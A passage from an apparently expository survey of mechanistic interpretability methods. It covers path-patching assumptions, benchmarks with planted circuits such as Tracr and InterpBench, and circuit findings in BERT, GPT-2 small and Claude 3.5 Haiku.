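Once an analyst has noised a component, calculating its INT takes only one more run, to denoise it, since all components share the two ordinary runs. But INT doesn't identify which other components are involved, and the backup node q shows that a component with an INT of zero can still have a hidden role. Finding such roles requires patching components in combination.

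### The assumptions and the errors they prevent

A single run can show that changing a path changes the output, but concluding that the network sends a particular piece of information along that path requires five assumptions.

- *The graph is fine enough.* One node may carry several messages, or send the same message along routes with opposite effects. If the nodes are too coarse, the score mixes the messages or lets the effects cancel. Finer nodes bring a different difficulty. The whole residual stream at one layer is a true bottleneck but hard to interpret, while smaller units that people can interpret are seldom bottlenecks.
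- *The counterfactual input changes only what the question is about.* If a prompt with a different name also has a different length, a path that carries the length can receive credit for carrying the name.
- *The parts do not interact.* If they do, noising, denoising and gradients can give the same path different scores. Reading any one of them as the path's own contribution is then a mistake, and so is adding up single scores to predict the effect of a group.
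- *Nothing compensates.* If another part can take over, a path that carries the information may score zero, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the information travels elsewhere.
- *Replaced values stay in the normal range.* Otherwise the score describes a state that the network never enters in ordinary use. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues make the same point about inputs: a loan applicant learns nothing useful from hearing that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

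## Tests on networks whose workings are known

Researchers cannot check path scores against the true mechanism of an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows that mechanism. Some therefore build or train a network to follow a known algorithm, score every edge, and check whether the edges that the algorithm uses score highest.

The usual summary of such a test is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the known circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

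These tests are better at exposing errors than at establishing accuracy. If a score ranks an unused edge above one that the algorithm needs, the ranking is wrong, and the researcher can look for the cause. A correct ranking shows that the score works on that kind of network, but it is evidence about an undecoded network only if the two networks are alike in the ways that affect the score.

### Compiling programs into weights

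*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that transforms the value at each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

One example network calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP block computes a variable called is_x, which is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. An attention head then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions. For the input "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1, so the output at the last position is ½.

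The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. Assign these components to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable.
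6. Write out the weights.

The network for the "x" program has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and the answer. Two of the network's four layers do nothing. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that ordinary transformers include.

### Recovery in compiled networks

Several methods recover compiled circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues reported in 2023 that ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, did so at any threshold above zero when it replaced the activations along pruned edges with zeros. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) trained a mask that switches individual neurons on or off, and recovered every neuron in programs that copy, reverse and swap tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reported an AUROC of 1.0 on all four of its compiled tasks.

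The test cannot rank methods when they all get perfect scores. It is also easy, because most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. The sparse autoencoder study counted part of an attention head as belonging to the circuit if it wrote anything substantial to the residual stream, so a method could pass by finding which components do anything at all.

Even when a network's workings are known, the edges that count as its circuit can depend on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studied two compiled programs, one that reverses a list and one that calculates the proportion of "x" tokens. The edges each program needed under zero ablation differed from those it needed under counterfactual ablation, also called *resampling*. For example, if an edge carries the same value on every input, resampling leaves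 that value unchanged but zero ablation replaces it with zero. Three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly when they used the ablation that defined it, but appeared to make mistakes when they used a different one.

Even when the program is known, whether an edge that carries only a constant belongs to the circuit depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher tracing how information about the input travels could reasonably leave the edge out, but one who wants a working subnetwork has to include it.

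### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with known circuits but more realistic weights. They started with *interchange intervention training* (IIT), an existing method that trains a new transformer to imitate a program's internal steps. The researcher first assigns each variable V in the program to particular heads or MLP blocks in the transformer. During training, both models receive an input b, but V and its assigned components take their values from another input s. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

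IIT loss = Σ Loss(program on b with V from s, transformer on b with V's components from s)

This loss leaves a loophole. Training never intervenes on components outside the planned circuit, so they can do part of the work. *Strict* IIT (SIIT) adds a second loss, which replaces the value of an outside component N and requires the answer to stay correct:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(correct output on b, transformer on b with N from s)

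InterpBench contains 86 networks made this way. Most implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of the two-name circuit from GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program networks in detail. For most components outside the circuit, resampling never changed the answer, and for the rest it changed the answer on at most 9% of input pairs. In networks trained with ordinary IIT, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

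The weights of SIIT networks also look more like those of conventionally trained networks than compiled weights do. For one program, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of the SIIT network and a conventionally trained one was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

The planted circuits are less certain under other ablations. In one network, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. On a program that repeats tokens, replacing any one outside component with its average had almost no effect, but replacing all of them at once reduced accuracy to 64%. Either small effects accumulated until they changed the answer, or the components interacted. The training of the 16 networks included interventions on only one outside component at a time, so it did little to prevent either.

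### How well the methods recover planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG with subnetwork probing (SP), which uses gradient descent to learn a mask over nodes or edges and penalises large circuits. The table compares their AUROCs on the 16 networks. The last column gives the chance that the first method's AUROC on one randomly chosen network is higher than the second method's on another, chosen independently.

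| Comparison | p-value | Chance that the first method does better |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| ACDC and SP on nodes | 0.0004 | 74% |
| ACDC and SP on edges | 0.028 | 54% |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.099 | 56% |
| EAP-IG and EAP | 0.0006 | 89% |

EAP was clearly the weakest. The ranking at the top is less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than SP on edges but that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. Yet the chance column gives ACDC a similarly small advantage over both. A p-value of 0.099 from 16 networks is weak evidence of a difference, but it isn't evidence that two methods are equally good. (A 54% chance would be far from significant in the unpaired test that the paper names, so the p-values probably come from a paired test, which compares methods network by network.)

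Gupta and colleagues suggest that EAP failed because the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly as a result of training to 100% accuracy. This is the saturation problem again, and it was probably made worse by their output measure for classification tasks, the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss approaches zero as the probability a network assigns to the right answer approaches 1. EAP-IG is less affected because its average includes inputs for which that probability is lower.

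*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports an AUROC for EAP on InterpBench of 0.73 with counterfactual ablation, 0.78 with mean ablation, and 0.77 with a replacement value optimised for each component. So even in small networks with planted circuits, EAP ranks an unused edge above a used one in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

A newer method does about as well as EAP and EAP-IG without intervening at all. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, proposed CircuitLasso, which records activations on many inputs and predicts each component from the earlier ones. It chooses the weights A that minimise

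‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where X contains the recorded activations. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. The remaining connections form the circuit. Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 synthetic InterpBench cases and the two-name task. They counted the edges that each method got wrong, and report accuracy on a par with EAP and EAP-IG at a fraction of the computation.

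CircuitLasso uses only correlations between activations, and Yin and colleagues say it isn't meant to recover the causal effect of each edge. It still succeeds on InterpBench, where components that vary together are often connected. A good result on InterpBench therefore doesn't show that a score measures causal influence correctly.

### Testing faithfulness against a known circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test faithfulness, the measure they use when the circuit is unknown. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made altered versions of the planted circuits in ten InterpBench networks by replacing some components with the same number of others. They scored each circuit's faithfulness with the KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full network on another 100. They used resampling for both measurements.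 The planted circuits gave the same answer as the full network 97.33–100% of the time.

A pair of circuits counted as *misranked* if the more faithful one had the lower agreement. The table shows the results for pairs that contained the planted circuit, across the ten networks.

| Ablation used for faithfulness | Pairs misranked | Average loss of agreement in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0–9.3% | 0.05–0.34 points |
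| Mean | 0–15.6% | 0.19–2.28 points |
| Zero | 0–77.2% | 0.37–61.29 points |

With resampling, the ranking mistakes hardly mattered. With zero ablation, the faithfulness scores often ranked a circuit above another that gave far more of the right answers. The comparison favored resampling, because the agreement test also used it. Some misranking is unavoidable, since the KL divergence compares whole distributions while agreement depends only on the top answer.

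Faithfulness was less reliable for choosing between two altered circuits than for identifying the planted one. In a network that scales a sequence by its largest element, it never misranked the planted circuit, even with zero ablation. But under resampling it misranked 4.5% of pairs of altered circuits, with an average loss of 11.63 points. Choosing between altered circuits is closer to what researchers do in ordinary networks, where every candidate may be wrong.

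### Why compiled networks have almost no interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect (INT), the gap between a node's noising and denoising scores, in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, the absolute value of INT was below 10⁻⁵ for every node and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a node changed the output.

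This happens because the compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Each operation reads only the variables that the program specifies for it, so patching a node affects only the operations that use its result. INT can be nonzero only if one of those operations also uses another value that differs between the two inputs.

The program that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens is a simple case. Let the reference input be "x a c x" and the counterfactual input "a a c x". The output at the last position is ½ on the first and ¼ on the second. The final attention head reads is_x, and nothing after is_x reads the original tokens. The output therefore depends on which version of is_x the head receives, whatever the bypass carries:

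INT = ½ − ½ − ¼ + ¼ = 0

A program that compares two counts can have an interaction, because the result of changing one count depends on the other.

Without interactions, a node gets the same score from noising as from denoising, so these programs can't be used to test which method is better when the two disagree. In ordinary transformers, later components read from a residual stream where many signals share the same dimensions, and normalisation rescales them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the interaction of one head in the two-name circuit cancels almost nine tenths of its denoising effect. They conclude that compiled benchmarks probably don't reflect the interactions in real transformers.

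This measurement covers the compiled networks, and the transformers that InterpBench trains from them may behave differently. In those transformers, averaging many outside components together did more damage than averaging each one alone.

### From planted circuits to ordinary networks

A method that fails on InterpBench could still work on the largest language models if the failure comes from something peculiar to the test networks. Gupta and colleagues, however, describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on those models. The tiny gradients that probably made EAP fail may be a product of SIIT, and a large language model seldom predicts its next word with such high confidence.

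The networks are also easier test cases than ordinary ones. Each performs a single task, and its planted circuit consists of whole heads and MLP blocks. To discourage backup behaviour in the 69 program networks added later, Gupta and colleagues changed the training to replace about half of the components outside the circuit at once. This makes the planted circuit more certain, but it also removes a main reason why patching scores miss causes, so a score that cannot detect backups could still do perfectly on these networks.

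Some programs are also harder than others to build into a network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied SIIT to 30 more programs and kept the eight whose networks passed a check for reproducing the intended computation. A benchmark built this way represents only programs on which SIIT works.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that no established method produces a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers often use circuits found by hand instead, but Conmy and colleagues warned that these probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

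When Gupta and colleagues resampled each component of GPT-2 small, some components outside the published two-name circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Resampling the first MLP block changed the answer almost every time, but the published analysis had not studied that block and so did not label it as inside or outside the circuit. If a score ranks the block highly, a comparison with the published circuit may count this as an error.

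### More than one explanation can pass

A planted circuit may not be the only explanation that fits the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual causal tests single out one explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation.

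They tested two strategies. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets what its parts compute. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network whose activations correspond to its variables. Neither strategy gave a unique answer:

- Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
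- Several algorithms matched the same network under intervention.
- A single algorithm matched different parts of the activation space.

The four-path network shows that several algorithms can fit the same network. Its output is a + b − ab. In one description, it adds the two inputs and subtracts their overlap, c = ab. In another, it computes e = b − ab, which is 1 only when b is 1 and a is 0, and adds e to a. One can test the second description by treating the combined signal on b → d and c → d as e and replacing it with its value on another input. The output changes exactly as the description predicts. A third description, with a and b swapped, passes the same kind of test.

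Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria rather than pass a single test. A more modest response is to accept any explanation that correctly predicts the network's behaviour and its response to changes. This may be enough for someone who wants to edit the network, but it means no longer claiming to have found the one algorithm the network uses.

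These tests cast more doubt on how path scores are interpreted than on the scores themselves. Once an analyst has fixed the graph, the inputs, the output measure and the method, a path such as a → c → d has one score, whichever description of the network is right. But finding a set of high-scoring paths doesn't show that it is the only sufficient set, or that the paths carry the variables a researcher has in mind.

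### The dispute over unrestricted mappings

The second strategy in that study uses *causal abstraction*, a formal definition of when a network implements an algorithm. An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The experimenter translates an activation, changes one variable, translates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. If the network's output always matches the algorithm's output after the same change, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

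Most studies use linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm.

The proof is possible because a complex map can itself perform the computation that someone using the test would attribute to the network. If every input produces a different activation, the map can recover the input from the activation and output the value the algorithm would have computed. After an intervention, the map can convert the new value back into an activation that makes the network produce the required output.

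Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with random weights, which cannot do the two-name task. With flexible enough maps, these models matched the algorithm for the task on 100% of interventions.

The theorem depends on complex maps, so one could avoid it by allowing only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues answer that this restriction assumes something about how networks store information, since a linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. But if more complex maps are allowed, there is no principled limit on how complex they can be. This is the dilemma in their paper's title, and they conclude that causal abstraction needs an explicit assumption about how networks encode information.

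InterpBench avoids part of the problem by assigning variables to whole components before training, so the map is simple and nobody can adjust it afterwards to make a test succeed. Ordinary networks come with no such assignment. Path scores don't need one, because they use the network's own nodes and edges, but the claim that a path carries a particular variable requires one. Given the results for the random models, a useful control for that claim is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the untrained network also passes, the test provides no evidence that training produced the mechanism.

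## Findings in trained language models

Researchers have no known mechanism to compare path scores against in ordinary language models, so they test the scores by intervening on the model. They remove everything except the high-scoring paths and see whether the model still does the task, or they change the signal on a path and see whether the output changes as predicted. They have run such tests on models ranging from a two-layer transformer to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

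### Influential paths in BERT

Lu and colleagues used influence patterns, their gradient scores for sequences of nodes, to study two versions of BERT. The smaller one, with six layers of eight attention heads, filled in a missing word in two tasks. In the agreement task, the word was "is" or "are" and had to match a subject separated from it by other words, as in "the farmer that the guards love is happy". In the reflexive task, the word had to match an earlier noun in number or gender. These tasks used six types of sentence, with 1,000 sentences of each type. The larger model, with twelve layers of twelve heads, classified 220 short texts as positive or negative.

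Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes that the pattern search picked, compared with the 11% expected from choosing at random among eight heads and one skip connection. In a typical agreement sentence, the subject's grammatical number stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where a single head carried it to the missing verb.

The 75.4% figure counts nodes and doesn't measure how much influence passes through them. It also partly reflects how transformers are built. A skip connection passes its signal on unchanged, so its derivative is always 1, and a head has to respond strongly to exceed that. But Lu and colleagues also tested the skip connections directly by replacing each one in a pattern with all the attention heads at that step. Accuracy dropped to between 48% and 58%, which is close to chance.

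The main test kept only the nodes on the patterns of words with a positive influence and set all other nodes to zero. Comparison tests kept the same number of nodes, chosen by conductance (the total contribution of the paths through a unit), internal influence (the average derivative at a unit) or attention weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Patterns" fix one token position per layer, while "single paths" also fix the head or skip connection at each step.

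| Task | Full model | Patterns | Conductance | Internal influence | Attention weights | Single paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, object relative clause | 96 | 96 | 93 | 66 | 61 | 70 |
| Agreement, subject relative clause | 100 | 99 | 91 | 71 | 55 | 62 |
| Agreement, sentence complement | 100 | 100 | 88 | 50 | 49 | 56 |
| Agreement, prepositional phrase | 100 | 96 | 90 | 56 | 63 | 65 |
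| Reflexive, number | 83 | 98 | 71 | 68 | 56 | 78 |
| Reflexive, gender | 73 | 99 | 95 | 50 | 65 | 89 |
| Sentiment | 92 | 97 | 94 | 49 | 47 | 86 |

Lu and colleagues summarise the advantage of patterns as 74% over attention-based explanations and 25% over layer-based ones. The lead over conductance, the best layer-based method, is smaller. Patterns averaged 98% across the seven tasks and conductance 89%.

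The last three rows show a problem with the test. On the gender task, the full model was right 73% of the time and the reduced model 99% of the time, but a faithful explanation of the model should reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes. In the grammar tasks, the output measure is the score of the correct word minus the score of the wrong one. The words kept are those that raise this measure, so the choice depends on the correct answer. The test shows that the kept nodes are enough to produce the right answer, but not that they explain what BERT does.

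Single paths did much worse on agreement, with 56–70% accuracy. In the grammar tasks, they made up fewer than two in every million paths but carried 14–21% of the positive influence, which was evidently not enough to choose a verb reliably. On sentiment, they carried only about 1% of the influence but still gave 86% accuracy, so a path's share of the influence poorly predicts how accurate the model is with that path alone.

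Some of the patterns may explain why BERT makes particular errors. In one group of agreement sentences, it was right 99% of the time when the verb in the clause was "hate", 100% for "love" and 82% for "like". "Hate" and "love" had more influence on the answer than "like", along more concentrated patterns. Lu and colleagues suspect that BERT treats them partly as singular nouns, which happens to help, but acknowledge that such interpretations need more quantitative support.

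### What induction heads read

In the standard account of induction, an induction head continues a repeated sequence using the output of a previous-token head in the preceding layer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour this account explains in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts held out from training.

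An attention head has three inputs. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position to determine where to read, and it copies a *value* from there. In the first hypothesis, the query of each of the two induction heads contains only the current token and the value contains only the token to be copied. Both arrive by skip connection, while the key arrives only through the previous-token head. All other paths into the induction heads get activations from another text.

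A score of 0% corresponds to the hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter at all, which changes the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. Restricting only the value explained 64.1% of the effect, restricting only the query 48.7%, and restricting only the key 53.3%. Restricting all three together explained 28.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three rounds.

| Hypothesis | What the induction heads may also read | Proportion explained |
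|---|---|---|
| Initial | nothing further | 28.2% |
| Positional | the relevant token as first-layer heads transform it | 48.6% |
| Longer context | up to three recent tokens in the query and key | 55.2% |
| Final | the token to be copied, in the key of one head | 73.5% |

The positional refinement came from looking at where the first-layer heads attend. Several attend strongly to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of that token, which the induction heads could have learned to read. Allowing this raised the score for the value to 86.2% and for the query to 72.6%, but the score for the key barely changed. This suggested that the key depends on tokens further back, so that the model can match a sequence of two or three tokens instead of one.

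For the last refinement, they examined which predictions had changed on individual texts. The reduced model did worse on words such as "Newport" that had appeared earlier, even when they weren't part of a longer repeated sequence. They concluded that one of the two induction heads, head 1.5, also does something simpler, which they call parroting. It raises the probability of any earlier token that tends to recur. This requires the head's key to include information about the candidate token, and adding the paths that carry that information brought the total to 73.5%.

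A separate comparison supports the distinction. On positions where induction helps, the longer-context hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect, and on positions where repeating any earlier token helps, about 46%. (These percentages follow from the paper's average effects. The same table implies 44% on the full data instead of 55.2%, so it probably covers head 1.5 alone.)

Adding paths usually raises the score, so part of the rise from 28.2% to 73.5% is unsurprising. The low starting score is more informative, because a textbook mechanism left more than two thirds of the effect unexplained even in a tiny model, on the behaviour it was meant to explain. The final version still leaves about a quarter unexplained.

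### The two-name circuit in GPT-2 small

On 100,000 sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, by an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted by function:

- Nine *duplicate-token*, *induction* and *previous-token heads* detect that "John" occurs twice.
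- Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pass this on to the last position and steer later heads away from "John".
- Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two *negative name mover heads* do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Eight *backup name mover heads* copy names when the name movers are missing.

They went beyond the path scores to find out what the signals contain. An S-inhibition head could steer later heads away from "John" by passing on either the name or its position. To test this, they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position information was different. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. With a different name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large.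 The S-inhibition heads therefore mostly pass on the name's position.

#### Backup heads and group knockouts

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads now affected the output directly. They picked the eight with the largest effects. Four behave much like name movers, and the others attend to both names equally, to the wrong name, or to the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test this.

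The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it. A circuit without the backup heads could also pass this test of faithfulness, so they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results differed little when they removed random sets of heads or whole functional groups. When they used a greedy search to find the heads whose removal made the results differ most, the differences reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit still lacks something that the model uses.

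They also built a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it scored better on faithfulness even though it was less complete.

#### The 2026 reanalysis

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts to study how the scores of single heads in this circuit depend on the rest of the model. Every counterfactual prompt had three unrelated names. The dependence is clearest for L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers. Adding the interaction (INT) of −2.281 to its denoising effect (PIE) of 2.575 gives a noising effect (NIE) of only 0.294.

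L9H9 alone can produce most of the model's preference for the right name, but removing it from the otherwise intact model barely reduces that preference. It ranks first among the model's 144 heads by PIE and twelfth by NIE. The four backup heads that resemble name movers fall further, from ranks 4–12 by PIE to 15–128 by NIE.

The nine heads that detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them does by PIE. When an analyst restores one of them in a counterfactual run, the later heads that would use its signal are still processing a sentence in which no name repeats.

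#### Why ablating every head does less damage

Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by more than ablating all 144 heads in the model.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups acted independently, ablating both would have an effect of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual effect is smaller by about 2.52, the size of the negative cross-interaction between the groups.

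This happens because the outside heads' contribution changes sign when the circuit is ablated. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. The outside heads therefore push the model towards the correct name in the first case and towards the wrong name in the second. The cross-interaction is the difference between the two effects.

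The totals make sense if the intact model's logit difference started near its usual average of 3.56. Ablating all the heads then leaves a difference close to zero, as expected when every head carries values from a sentence about three other people. Ablating only the circuit lowers it to about −1.2, which means the wrong name gets the higher logit. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result isn't due to a few odd sentences.

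The fall of 1.44 means that the circuit kept only about 60% of the usual logit difference, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. They replaced activations with averages, while the reanalysis used values from single counterfactual prompts.

#### Which backups really take over

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers changed the effects of three of the four backup heads that resemble them by at most 0.02, although a backup head should matter more once the heads it backs up are gone. Other backup heads changed more. The effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

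This means that the negative INT of those three heads cannot come from taking over the name movers' function. The result doesn't quite contradict Wang and colleagues, who selected backup heads by their direct effect on the output after mean ablation, while the reanalysis measured each head's whole effect with counterfactual values.

The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, but for different reasons. Ablating an S-inhibition head removes the route that the detecting heads' signal takes, so those heads become less useful. It also makes the negative name movers less harmful, and ablating L8H6 roughly halves the damage that each of the two negative name movers does.

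### Attribution graphs of production models

Attention heads, MLP blocks and most single neurons each take part in many unrelated behaviours. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore first rebuild part of the model from units that are easier to interpret.

The replacement is a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its units, called a *feature*, reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active per token, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

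Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder changes the model considerably. In an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts, though the test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for a given prompt. They add error terms to correct for differences from the original activations, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values on that prompt. The local replacement model's outputs then match the original model's exactly, though it may compute them differently.

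Freezing makes the connections between features linear, so each edge has a simple score:

score of edge s → t = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier feature, and w(s → t) sums over every linear route from s to t through skip connections and frozen attention heads. The scores of the edges into a feature add up to its total input before its activation threshold applies, so completeness holds again, but only one step at a time and only for the frozen model. An *attribution graph* consists of these features and edges plus the input tokens, error terms and outputs. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

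Freezing attention patterns also hides why an attention head attended to a position, so the graph shows only what information the head moved. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by directing attention, which the method doesn't score.

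#### Checking the graphs by intervention

A graph describes the replacement model, so it supplies only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested such hypotheses in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut that skips Texas. They labelled and grouped the features first, then intervened:

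- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the "capital" features had the reverse pattern.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The last result is the most convincing because the predicted change was to a specific new answer, the capital of California, which merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce.

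In a second case, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

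Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed because the procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. After that layer, a prediction can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the predicted effect or because an indirect route in the graph doesn't exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The interventions are also stronger than ordinary ablation because they suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which may push the model into unusual states.

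Ameisen and colleagues describe their intervention results as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This judgement concerns the direction and rough pattern of effects and doesn't give a success rate for individual edges. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

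Later work lets outsiders apply the method to prompts they choose. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for finding circuits of features, which can also be used through Neuronpedia, a website with a simpler interface. Anthropic released the library with attribution graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed, and invited others to interpret them.

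### What a case study can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs". The Sacramento experiment is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step on that prompt. We can't infer from it how often the model uses such steps, because the researchers chose cases in which their tools had worked. We also can't determine how much of the computation the graph missed without a list of everything the model does.

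Without a known correct answer, disagreements between methods are hard to settle. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", with a number from 0 to 100 in place of N, and looked for the attention heads that use N to predict the number after the hyphen. Adding random noise to the input identified more heads than patching in activations from a prompt with a different number. In GPT-2 small, noise reaching head 5.6 reduced the probability of a numerical answer from 88.1% to 82.5%, while patching the head left it at 88.0%.

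They suggest that this head detects whether a number comes before the hyphen, regardless of which number it is. If so, both results would be correct answers to different questions. But they add that without a ground truth, nobody can say conclusively which set of heads better represents the mechanism.

The two-name circuit is better supported than most substitutes for ground truth, because Wang and colleagues tested groups of heads and checked what many of them do. But which heads look important depends on the counterfactual prompt. When the counterfactual uses three unrelated names, the induction head L5H5 ranks second by NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 if the counterfactual exchanges the two names instead. A name still repeats in the exchanged sentence, so the outputs of heads that detect repetition should change little.

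The choice between exchanging the names and using unrelated ones also affects how closely noising and denoising agree. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between their rankings of heads was 0.919 with exchanged names and 0.509 with unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. How well a method scores against the published circuit can therefore depend on whether it uses the same prompts that were used to find the circuit.

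A partial remedy is to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that did this, and the share of cases in which the model favored the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The result supports the general account of the mechanism, but not the role of every head in it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

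### Whether answers depend on written reasoning

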